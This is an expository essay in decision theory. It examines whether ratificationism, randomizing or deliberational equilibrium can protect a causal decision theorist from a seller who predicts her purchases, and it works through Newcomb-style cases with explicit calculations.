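# Can Deliberation or Randomizing Protect a Causal Decision Theorist from a Seller Who Predicts Her?

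## Causal decision theory and the seller who predicts

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the option with the highest causal expected utility. An agent calculates this by averaging the option's payoffs across the states of the world that she cannot affect, weighting each payoff by her credence in that state (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability). She does not adjust the weights for what her choice would reveal about the world. The main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that one should choose the option that it would be the best news to learn one had chosen. An evidentialist looks at an option's conditional expectation, which is the average payoff the agent expects given that she takes the option, including what taking it reveals. The two theories usually recommend the same option, but they differ when an act is a sign of some state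 that it does not cause. The usual way to construct such a case is to have somebody predict the act beforehand.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, is the best known of these cases. The agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he foresaw that she would take only that box; otherwise he left it empty. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, works through the case with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Taking one box then has a conditional expectation of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both has 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so EDT recommends one box. Let q be the agent's credence, before she chooses, that the million is there. The causal expected utility of taking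 one box is $1,000,000q, and that of taking both is $1,000,000q + $1,000. CDT recommends both boxes because her choice cannot affect whether the million is there, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

CDT has several formal versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis's 1981 version defines the causal expected utility of an option A as the sum of P(K) × U(K and A) over all hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on her present acts. An evidentialist uses P(K given A) instead of P(K). When a prediction has already been made and determines what each act would yield, the hypotheses K are the possible predictions.

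In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory ranks taking both boxes $1,000 ahead of taking only one, however sure the agent becomes that she will take both. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, the ranking changes with the agent's confidence about what she will do. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

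Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces how the man's preference changes as he deliberates. If he first thinks the book probably says Damascus, Aleppo has the higher causal expected utility. But as he comes to believe that he will go to Aleppo, he gains evidence that the book says Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look better. If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and he trusts the book to be right nine times in ten, then once he is set on Aleppo, its expected utility is 0.1 and that of Damascus is 0.9. Once he settles on Damascus instead, the values swap. This is decision instability, in which deciding on any option gives a reason to prefer another.

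Armendt thinks instability does not count against CDT, because the theory properly evaluates options by the beliefs the agent has at the time, and here those beliefs keep changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more cautiously that the problem does not refute CDT but shows that it needs generalizing. It also matters that the instability in Damascus leaves the man no worse off than another theory would. If he has to settle on one city or the other, his chance of surviving is one in ten either way, and nobody profits from his wavering.

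### The standard offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which a seller extracts money from a causal decision theorist. They call it the Adversarial Offer, or the standard offer for short in this report. Two boxes, B1 and B2, are for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. Both believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average amount of money she ends up with. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't specify how the remaining 0.25 divides between the two wrong predictions. Suppose it divides evenly, so that if she buys B1, there is a 0.125 chance that the seller predicted B2 and a 0.125 chance that he predicted no purchase.

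| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first half of the charge against CDT is that buying loses money on average. Given that the buyer takes B1, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so she expects 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The even split of the seller's errors makes no difference, because either error leaves $3 in the box. B2 has the same conditional expectation. The seller takes in $1 per sale and pays out 75 cents on average, so he can expect to make $25 over a hundred sales. Since declining has a conditional expectation of $0, EDT recommends declining.

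The second half is that CDT nevertheless recommends buying. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences, before she has made up her mind, that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. They add up to 1. B1 contains money if the seller predicted anything other than B1, so her credence that it is full is p0 + p2, and its causal expected utility is $3 × (p0 + p2) − $1. For B2 the figure is $3 × (p0 + p1) − $1. Now add the two credences that a box is full:

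(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0.

This sum is never less than 1, so at least one of the two credences must be 1/2 or more. Buying the corresponding box has a causal expected utility of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining has an expected utility of $0, so CDT, applied to these initial credences, recommends buying a box.

A buyer who thinks the three predictions equally likely gives each box a 2/3 chance of being full and rates each at $1. If she suspects that she tends to choose B1, and has credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the predictions B1, B2 and no purchase, she rates B1 at −$0.40 but B2 at $1.70. Expecting to be cautious doesn't protect her either, because with a credence of 0.8 that the seller predicted no purchase, and 0.1 for each box, she rates both boxes at $1.70. Her rating of the better box falls to its minimum, $0.50, only when she is certain that the seller predicted a purchase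 and thinks B1 and B2 equally likely.

The proof relies on the seller always filling at least one box, which he does because he knows the buyer can buy at most one. Together the boxes therefore hold at least $3, an average of at least $1.50 per box, and each costs $1. The buyer is right about all of this, but the box she ends up buying is not an average box, and she sees this as soon as she has paid. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, she then agrees with the seller that the box she bought is empty with probability 0.75 and worth less in expectation than the $1 she paid.

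### Why a voluntary loss is thought worse

Causal decision theorists are used to ending up poorer than evidentialists. In Newcomb's problem, most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and most who take both leave with $1,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". When a two-boxer chooses, the opaque box is almost certainly empty already, and $1,000 is the most she can get. Lewis did not claim that this reply would persuade one-boxers, who can consistently go on thinking that their millions show one-boxing is rational. He called the result a standoff.

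Wells develops the reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people he judges to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who leaves the $1,000 behind every month will still grow far richer than a green-eyed woman who always takes both boxes, but nobody would conclude that leaving the money is wise. Wells argues that wealth reflects the quality of people's choices only when they had an equal opportunity to succeed. He contrasts this case with a box that holds either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin toss. Anyone may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 each time on average, and those who buy it lose $2,000. Everyone has the same opportunity here, so those who end up poor do so only because of their own choices.

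The standard offer looks much more like the coin toss than like the blue eyes. Declining pays $0 under every prediction, so a buyer who loses a dollar could have kept it by declining. At least one box is always full, so everyone who meets the seller, whatever her decision theory, has an option that would pay her $2. A buyer who finds B1 empty could have made $2 by buying B2, so she cannot say, as Lewis's two-boxer can, that there was no money to be had.

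A causal decision theorist might reply that the person who declines also misses out on money, since she could have bought a full box, and both boxes were full if the seller predicted her correctly. She does, but the buyer misses out on more on average. The decliner always ends up $2 short of the best she could have done. The buyer ends up $3 short three times in four and otherwise nothing short, which averages $2.25, or 25 cents worse than declining.

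Oesterheld and Conitzer have two further reasons for treating voluntary loss as a separate matter. A loss is voluntary if the agent could have walked away losing nothing. One reason concerns what we can fairly demand of a decision theory. We can't require a theory to earn the most in every problem, because any theory will earn less than some rival in a problem that pays people simply for following the rival. But such problems provide no general way to make an agent give up money she was free to keep. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist foresees that the opaque box will be empty and would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play.

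The other, practical reason is that people have an incentive to make an offer that takes money from causal decision theorists, whereas Newcomb's problem is so unlikely to arise that a two-boxer can ignore whatever it would cost her. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a version in which the buyer foresees on Monday what she will do on Tuesday and pays 20 cents to avoid getting the offer.

### Three ways out, and what the seller must foresee

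The proof relies on the buyer's credences before she deliberates. Schwarz objects to this in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He prefers a form of CDT on which an option must maximize expected utility at the time of choice, and on that view she cannot rationally choose to buy either box. Armendt's remarks on Damascus suggest a similar objection, since a rational choice should rest on all of the agent's relevant beliefs at the time she makes it, and a buyer who is about to take B1 has learned something relevant. She now thinks B1 is full with probability 0.25 and B2 is full with probability 0.875, so buying B1 has an expected value of −$0.25 and buying B2 has an expected value of $1.625. If she switches to B2, these figures are reversed, and she is in the position of the man in Damascus, except that she can also decline to buy.

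A causal decision theorist might try three alternatives to buying the box that first looks best. She might decline, but she would need a reason that the proof doesn't already rule out, since some box always rates at least $0.50 on her initial credences. She might mix, which means performing her options with set probabilities, normally by using a coin or some other chance device. Or she might insist on a ratifiable option, one that has the highest causal expected utility given the beliefs she would have on deciding to take it. None of the three acts in the table is ratifiable, so a buyer who insists on ratifiability also needs a mixed act, or some account of what to do if no option is ratifiable.

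Much then depends on whether the seller can predict her choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume in the standard offer that the buyer has no randomizing device whose outcome the seller cannot predict with high accuracy. The seller needs to predict her choice only slightly better than chance, which answers a defender of CDT who objects that nobody predicts people with high accuracy. If he is right with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε > 0, he profits on average by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in whichever of the two boxes he expects her to leave. With 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. Suppose he puts in $2.10. At least one box then has a causal expected utility of 5 cents or more, so she buys, and he pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or about 94 cents, for every dollar he takes in.

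As evidence that people are predictable to that degree, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite rock-paper-scissors, in which most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The bot uses its opponent's earlier moves, so its record is better evidence about a seller who has watched the buyer for a while than about one who has just met her. Their other example is a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller with its source code can predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude that such a program cannot follow CDT. They answer the objection that CDT was never meant for cases like these by arguing that the standard offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to set CDT apart from its rivals.

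The remaining case is a buyer who reconsiders until neither box looks better than the other and then has to act. The seller may be able to predict that she will get stuck but not what she will do next. Schwarz thinks that in this case she should stay undecided, and that she will profit in expectation. If the seller can also predict how her indecision will end, then on Schwarz's account she has neither a stable choice nor a stable state of indecision.

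## Ratificationism: choosing only what still looks best once chosen

Schwarz's demand that an option still maximize expected utility at the time of choice goes back to Richard Jeffrey, who advised agents in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". He called an option that meets this standard ratifiable, and ratificationism is the view that a rational agent chooses only ratifiable options.

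### Jeffrey's evidential version

Jeffrey, an evidentialist, hoped to reach the verdicts of causal decision theory without using the notion of causation. To do this, he separated an act from the final decision to perform it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the idea precise by calling an act ratifiable if, given the decision to perform it, its conditional expectation is at least as high as that of any other act. The agent imagines that she has decided on the act but might slip and do something else.

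Jeffrey's example was a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each serve four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who expects the other to choose as he does finds silence the better news, so EDT recommends it. Once he has decided on silence, he can infer that the other will probably stay silent too, and Jeffrey assumed that whether he then carried out his decision would give him no further evidence about the other's choice. Confessing would then spare him a year, so silence is not ratifiable. Confessing is ratifiable, because a prisoner who has decided to confess expects four years if he goes through with it and ten if he doesn't.

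Jeffrey had given up the doctrine by the time the book came out. Bas van Fraassen had pointed out that whatever kept one prisoner from carrying out his decision might affect the other in the same way. A slip would then be evidence about the other prisoner, which makes silence ratifiable and confessing not. Sobel finds this story implausible but thinks its mere possibility refutes the doctrine. He adds a case in which a man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. The man also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice, whenever there is some left, and that he will go for popcorn only if the signal moves him. If he decided to stay in his seat and then learned that he was going anyway, that would be strong evidence that there was popcorn left. Staying is therefore not ratifiable on Jeffrey's test, although it is plainly the sensible choice.

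### The causal definition and the motive

In both failures the act still counts as evidence after the decision. Causal theorists let only the decision count. They update the agent's credences on it, hold those credences fixed, and then rate every option by its causal expected utility. Option A is ratifiable if and only if

U(A | deciding on A) ≥ U(B | deciding on A) for every option B.

Here U(B | deciding on A) is the sum, over all states K outside the agent's control, of P(K | deciding on A) times the utility of doing B in K. *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper 1986) defends a definition of this kind, as Paul Weirich did in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both condition on the agent's performing A, not on her deciding to. The two conditions can differ if she might fail to do what she decides, but that is not a concern when she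 is choosing whether to hand over a dollar.

Harper's rule is to discard every unratifiable option and choose, from the rest, one with the highest causal expected utility on present credences. He calls this radical because it can exclude the option that currently looks best. Sobel proposed a forerunner in 1983. His *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason* (1990) distinguishes actions that maximize expected utility from actions for which a decision would be stable. It also distinguishes beliefs just before an action from beliefs at the time of the action. Theorists disagree about which of these matter to rationality. Harper's rule requires stability and then maximizes expected utility on the beliefs held before the action.

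The motive for ratificationism is that an agent should not make a choice she knows she will want to undo. As Harper puts it, committing to an unratifiable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. The buyer of B1 would like to take her choice back before anyone opens the box, unlike a gambler who regrets a good bet only because it lost. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states two principles that would capture this motive, though he does not make ratifiability a condition of rational choice. A strong "No Regrets" principle forbids any option the agent knows she will regret choosing. A weak one forbids such an option only if she has an alternative she would not regret.

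*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) gives a more theoretical reason to take ratifiability seriously. Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information and then choose an option that maximizes causal expected utility. She also knows which option she will choose for each thing she might learn, including how she will break ties. Skyrms proves that she must already be certain of choosing an option that is ratifiable now. If several possible pieces of information would each lead her to choose A, then A is best given each of them, so it is also best given only that one of them has arrived. She learns exactly this from choosing A, so A is best given that she chooses it. An agent who expects to take an unratifiable option therefore lacks some part of this self-knowledge.

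Rabinowicz once thought that stability deserved at least some weight, but in *Ratifiability and stability* (1988) he argues that it gives an agent no reason for or against an option.

### What is ratifiable in the standard offer

Each row of the table below gives the causal expected utility of all three acts, calculated with the credences the buyer would have after making the decision on the left.

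| Having decided on | B1 | B2 | Declining | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 | No |
| B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 | No |
| Declining | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 | No |

The figures in the bottom row come from the seller's filling rule. If she decides to decline, there is a 0.75 probability that he predicted this and filled both boxes. B1 is empty only if he wrongly predicted that she would choose B1, which has probability 0.125. Buying B1 therefore has an expected value of 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625, and the same is true of B2.

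An evidentialist chooses by the conditional expectations on the diagonal. A ratificationist instead compares each diagonal figure with the others in its row, and the diagonal figure is never the highest. The strong No Regrets principle therefore forbids all three acts. The weak principle forbids none of them, because she would regret all three, so it allows her to buy a box.

Now give her a fair coin whose outcome the seller cannot foresee, and let her buy B1 on heads and B2 on tails. Let q1, q2 and q0 be her credences, once she has decided to toss, that he predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. The toss is worth

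1/2 × [$3 × (1 − q1) − $1] + 1/2 × [$3 × (1 − q2) − $1] = $0.50 + $1.50 × q0,

which is at least 50 cents whatever he predicted. To find out whether the toss is ratifiable, we need q1 and q2 as well. A natural assumption is that her credences on deciding to toss are the average of those she would have on deciding to buy B1 and on deciding to buy B2. This gives 0.4375 for each box and 0.125 for no purchase. Each box is then full with probability 0.5625 and worth about 69 cents, and so is the toss. Nothing beats it, so it is ratifiable. When the coin lands heads, she learns nothing about the prediction, so she has no reason to wish that it had landed tails.

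Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that an agent with finitely many options to mix always has a ratifiable act if two conditions hold. The first is that randomizing carries no penalty, so that the outcome of a mixed act is just the corresponding mixture of outcomes. The second is the averaging assumption used above, which amounts to saying that the decision to randomize is not in itself evidence of anything. The proof resembles Nash's proof that games have equilibria. It assigns to every mixed act the set of acts that would be best given that she performs it, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some mixed act belongs to its own set. In the standard offer, the only such act is choosing between the boxes with a fair coin. If she gave B1 more than half the weight, she would think it more likely that the seller had predicted B1 and would prefer B2. Declining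 gets no weight, because at least one box always looks better.

The averaging assumption can fail. Joyce discusses an assassin who may have a brain lesion that makes people both more likely to shoot and certain to miss. If she lets a chance device decide, she may learn nothing about the lesion from deciding to use it, and then no mixture of shooting and refraining is ratifiable. The buyer can face a similar problem. Suppose she starts with credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase, and that deciding to toss a coin leaves them unchanged. The toss is then worth 65 cents to her and B2 is worth $1.70, so the toss is not ratifiable, even though it would still make her money on average.

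Harper has a reason from game theory for counting mixed acts among an agent's options, apart from their usefulness in hard cases. He reads Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game in which the man gets −100 if he meets Death and 0 if he escapes. Staying and fleeing are both unstable, but going to each city with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected utility of −50 whatever Death does, provided that Death can foresee which mixture the man adopts but not how it comes out. Game theorists keep the idea of equilibrium even though some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies, and Harper sees no more reason to reject ratifiability because some decisions need mixed acts. He also doubts that the man needs a coin. If careful reasoning leaves the man equally inclined towards the two cities, and he then has to choose or acts on a whim, his own mind serves as the chance device.

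### A seller who leaves both boxes empty

Suppose the seller now leaves both boxes empty when he predicts that the buyer will decline, and otherwise fills the box he expects her to leave, as before. A buyer who has decided to decline thinks that B1 is full only if the seller wrongly predicted that she would buy B2. B1 is therefore worth 0.125 × $3 − $1 = −$0.625 to her, and so is B2. Declining is worth $0, so it is ratifiable. Buying either box is not, since a buyer who has decided on B1 values it at −$0.625 and B2 at 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25.

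Against this seller, ratificationism protects a buyer who cannot randomize. If she simply acted on initial credences of 0.45 for each box and 0.1 for no purchase, she would rate each box at 35 cents, buy one, and lose 62.5 cents on average. Because she must choose a ratifiable option, she declines. If she has an unforeseeable coin, tossing it is also ratifiable, and by the averaging assumption it is worth about 31 cents. Under Harper's rule, she then uses her present credences to choose between declining and tossing, and she tosses if her credence that the seller predicted no purchase is below 1/3. Either way, she does not lose money on average.

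The seller, however, decides how to fill the boxes. If he fills both when he predicts no sale, he loses 37.5 cents per sale on average, because one buyer in eight finds $3 in a box he would otherwise have left empty. In return, declining stops being ratifiable, so the buyer loses her one stable way of refusing. The seller doesn't even need to put in the full $3. If he puts x dollars in each box when he predicts no purchase, a buyer who has decided to decline values buying either box at 0.75x + 0.375 − 1, which is positive once x is more than about 83 cents, less than the $1 price of a box.

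Ratifiability does not always favor the better option, either. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* describes a nearly perfect predictor who offers an agent a black box and a white box for free. If he expects her to take the black one, he puts $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If he expects her to take the white one, he puts $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. She may also take neither and receive one cent, and if he expects this, he leaves both boxes empty. Taking neither is the only ratifiable act that doesn't involve mixing, but opening either box is practically certain to bring her at least a dollar. The structure is the same as in the seller's variant, except that here opening a box pays. Declining is ratifiable in both cases because the boxes are empty when the predictor expects her to decline, but that doesn't show what she would get by opening one.

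### When nothing is ratifiable

A buyer without a coin has no ratifiable act in the standard offer, but she must still do something. Harper calls such cases "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. The strong No Regrets principle implies something stronger, that she faces a dilemma in which every option is irrational. Buying a box is not rational on either view, but neither view gives her a reason to keep her dollar instead.

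Skyrms suggests that an agent who can see in advance that she has no ratifiable option may as well ignore ratifiability and take whichever option has the highest expected utility at the moment. In the standard offer, the original proof then applies to her again, so she buys a box and loses money on average.

The fallback in Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) has a very different result. Weirich thinks that a comprehensive theory should say what to do even when mixing is unavailable. He also objects that an agent who follows Harper's rule chooses among ratifiable options by utilities that are out of date once she has decided. Suppose a benevolent predictor pays an agent 1 for taking A or 2 for taking B if he predicted her choice correctly, and nothing otherwise. Both options are ratifiable. If she is 90% confident that he predicted A, she rates A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, so she takes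 A under Harper's rule, although a person who takes B gets twice as much when predicted correctly.

Weirich's own rule eliminates an option if an agent who has chosen it sees some rival as better, unless a chain of equally good or better options leads from that rival back to the original. He proves that at least one option survives in any finite problem. Among the survivors, the agent takes the one with the best expectation when she also counts the circumstances that would have led her to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, the rule eliminates taking one box, because someone who has chosen it sees $1,000 more in taking both, and no chain leads back to one box. In the standard offer, B1, B2 and declining all survive, because an agent set on any one of them prefers either of the others. The final expectations are −$0.25 for each box and $0 for declining, so she declines.

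Weirich's rule thus takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses the seller, as a causal decision theorist seeking protection would want. The drawback is that it decides by the evidentialist's figures, and it has the buyer decline while she believes that each box is worth $1.625 to her. Schwarz makes this sort of complaint against evidentialists, using a version of his two-box case without the option of taking neither. They take the black box for its $2 while nearly certain that the white one holds $1,000,000. The complaint should trouble anyone who adopted ratificationism to avoid foreseeable regret. Others measure how far each option falls short of being ratifiable and choose by that.

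The remaining response is to insist that the agent can always mix, so the problem never arises. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a decision theory should work in a wide range of situations, including ones where the agent expects to be somewhat predictable. They add that even a truly random device is not enough if the seller empties the boxes when he foresees that she will use it. Skyrms had already warned that we should not assume that a ratifiable act exists, since randomizing may be costly or its outcome predictable. Armendt likewise advises care about "solving" a decision problem by adding options and then solving the new problem.

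The best reply to this objection comes from Schwarz, who argues that the agent's options already include mixed ones. An agent deliberating about a journey to Aleppo should take into account that she will have to hire a horse and may never arrive. On his view, her options are strictly speaking decisions, the states of mind in which deliberation ends, rather than journeys. Deliberation can also end in indecision, and a precise state of indecision is in effect a mixture of decisions. Being torn equally between B1 and B2 is then an option in its own right, and the buyer can take it without tossing a coin. In his two-box case with the option of taking neither, both indecision and taking neither are ratifiable, and he would have the agent choose whichever has the higher expected utility given that she chooses it, which is indecision.

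This answers the charge that ratificationists simply add convenient options. But it does not make the options less predictable, and the buyer still has no stable choice if the seller can foresee how her indecision will end. Schwarz is not entirely convinced by his own reply, since somebody might punish indecision, or the agent might dislike leaving things open. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he wonders whether problems in which even indecision is unstable are a reason to relax the ratifiability requirement.

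## Arntzenius: rational credences at the end of deliberation

In the standard offer, a buyer without a coin has no option that would still look best after she chose it. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008), like ratificationists, wants to rule out foreseeable regret, but he places this requirement on an agent's beliefs about her own acts when she stops deliberating. Under fairly mild conditions, some set of beliefs meets the requirement even when no act is ratifiable, so his theory gives an answer in cases where Harper's makes no recommendation.

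Arntzenius calls this requirement Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". Under this maxim, someone who decides rationally should never know in advance that she will come to regret her choice. He first uses a version of it against EDT. Mary faces a small Newcomb's problem, with $10 at stake in the opaque box and $1 in the other, and EDT tells her to take only the opaque box. She types her choice into a computer and then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. She knows as she types that, whether the opaque box turns out to be full or empty, she will then rate taking both boxes $1 higher. A causal theorist avoids the problem. New information can change only her credences in the states, and her present credences equal the average of those she expects to have later, so her later ratings of each act must average out to her present ones.

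Arntzenius also denies that evidentialists always end up richer. Suppose Mary must bet on one of two baseball teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and the Yankees win 90% of their games. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If Mary is an evidentialist, she reckons the Red Sox bet $1 better either way, so she always makes it and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. Unlike the buyer, however, Mary does not lose money voluntarily, because she has to bet on one team or the other.

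### Skyrms's model, step by step

Causal decision theory violates Piaf's maxim when decisions are unstable. Arntzenius's example, Psycho Johnny, comes from Andy Egan. Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die too. Not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, so pushing has a causal expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But he thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to push. His credence that he is one is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't. Once he is sure that he will push, the expected utility of pushing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets his decision. If he becomes sure that he won't push, the expected utility of pushing is 10, and he regrets not pushing.

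Arntzenius's way out is a model of deliberation that he credits to Skyrms. Armendt traces it to a 1982 paper on causal decision theory, and Skyrms (1990) developed it in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. As Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, describes the model, an agent who is still undecided has a probability for each act she is considering. She then repeats four steps:

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her present credences about the world.
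2. She calculates the utility of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities, weighted by her present probabilities for the acts.
3. She raises the probabilities of acts that beat the status quo and lowers others to make room.
4. She revises her credences about the world to fit the new probabilities.

Skyrms says that a rule for the third step "seeks the good" if it raises an act's probability only when the act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts. The agent adjusts her credences gradually because her calculations may give her new information about what the acts are worth. She stops at a deliberational equilibrium, where further reflection on the utilities of her acts would not change her credences about which act she will perform.

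Skyrms took one such rule from a construction that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator by Schwarz, gives the formula. If an act A beats the status quo, Cov(A) is the amount by which it does so; otherwise Cov(A) is 0. The new probability of A is

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + the sum of Cov over all acts),

where k is a constant that sets the pace. The higher it is, the more slowly the agent changes her mind.

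Let p be Johnny's credence that he will push. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.9p, so pushing is worth 10 − 99p. To start with a credence of 0.01 in being a psychopath, he must have a credence of about 0.011 in pushing. With k set to 100, he goes through these stages:

| Round | Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psychopath | Utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.011 | 0.010 | 8.90 |
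| 1 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.04 |

Johnny's credences stop changing when 10 − 99p = 0, which gives him a credence of 10/99 in pushing and 1/11 in being a psychopath. Arntzenius prints 10/110 and 9/110, which is an arithmetical error. At those credences pushing would still be worth 1, so Johnny would keep becoming more inclined to push.

If Johnny revised his credences more hastily, with k set to 1, they would never settle. His credence in pushing would jump from about 1% to 90%, fall back to about 1%, and keep swinging between the two. Arntzenius can accept this because he regards the step-by-step process only as an aid to seeing that equilibria exist. On his account, an ideally rational person never has the wrong credences, so she is in equilibrium all along.

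### Judging credences instead of acts

Johnny's deliberation leaves him about 10% confident that he will push. Arntzenius calls this a mixed decision. He tentatively holds that making a mixed decision is just having certain credences in one's acts at the end of a rational deliberation, so Johnny has not decided to push with a probability of 10%. On this view, decision theory determines how confident Johnny should be that he will push, but not whether pushing is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least".

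Arntzenius adopts the view because he likes the alternative less. To decide to push with a probability of 10%, Johnny would need a chance device that he could set to 10% and that would then act for him. People hardly ever have such a device. Arntzenius doubts that their brains contain one, whereas Harper thought that the mind of the man in Damascus might serve as one. An agent with such a device would also face a different decision problem, in which every possible setting was a further act.

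Arntzenius favors the causal version of his deliberational decision theory. On this version, a rational agent finishes deliberating with credences in equilibrium under a rule that seeks the good, as measured by causal expected utility. He leaves open which act she may then perform, a question Joyce takes up.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Suppose an agent has finitely many acts and there are finitely many states of the world. Her possible credence distributions then form a finite-dimensional set that is convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points) and compact (closed and bounded). A full round of deliberation maps each distribution in this set to a distribution in the same set. If this map is continuous, so that slightly changing her initial credences only slightly changes her final ones, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the round leaves at least one distribution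 unchanged. Any such distribution is an equilibrium.

In Johnny's case, a graph of his credence in pushing after a round against his credence before it is enough to show why. A round raises his credence if it starts at 0 and lowers it if it starts at 1. The curve therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so if it is continuous, it must cross the diagonal somewhere.

Arntzenius considers continuity a mild assumption. It holds if the agent adjusts her credences in her acts by an expected-utility rule and keeps fixed her credences about the world given each act, as Johnny did. In a footnote he discusses predictors who react to the agent's final credences. His proof covers them as long as their reactions vary continuously with those credences. It does not cover a predictor who pays a large sum to anyone whose final credences are mixed and nothing to anyone who is certain what she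 will do. He sets this predictor aside because the laws of physics are probably continuous, in which case no physical system could behave like that.

A seller might well want to punish indecision by leaving both boxes in the standard offer empty if the buyer will finish deliberating less than certain of her act, and filling them as usual otherwise. Then no equilibrium exists, because if she is undecided, she thinks the boxes are empty and prefers to decline, and if she is certain of any act, some box looks better than that act.

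Now suppose the seller's chance of emptying the boxes rises continuously from 0 if the buyer is certain what she will do to 1 if her highest credence is 99% or less. There is then exactly one equilibrium, in which she is more than 99% confident that she will decline. Her remaining doubt leads him to empty the boxes about 62% of the time, which makes each box worth exactly its price to her. He would sell almost nothing, so in this case the continuity assumption does not hide a danger to the buyer.

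In a more troubling case from Schwarz, Death predicts the traveler's city correctly 60% of the time, and Death's sister will kill the traveler if he ends up unsure where he is going. Equal credence in the two cities is still an equilibrium, because the sister's threat makes both cities worse by the same amount. But a traveler who settled on one city would have a 40% chance of surviving. In Arntzenius's theory, an agent's credences matter only through the utilities they give to her acts, so a penalty for having those credences does not lead her to change them.

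### The equilibrium of the standard offer

Let q1, q2 and q0 now be the buyer's credences that she will buy B1, buy B2 and decline, and suppose that her credences about the prediction given each act stay fixed as she deliberates. Her credence that the seller predicted B1 is 0.75q1 + 0.125(1 − q1), or 0.125 + 0.625q1. B1 is full unless he made that prediction, so

U(B1) = $3 × (0.875 − 0.625q1) − $1 = $1.625 − $1.875q1,

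and U(B2) = $1.625 − $1.875q2 in the same way.

At least one of q1 and q2 is no more than 1/2, so at least one box is always worth at least $0.6875. Declining is worth $0, so the buyer cannot be in equilibrium while she gives it any credence. B2 looks better if she thinks she is more likely to buy B1, and vice versa. The only equilibrium is therefore a credence of 1/2 in buying each box, where each is worth $1.625 − $0.9375 = $0.6875.

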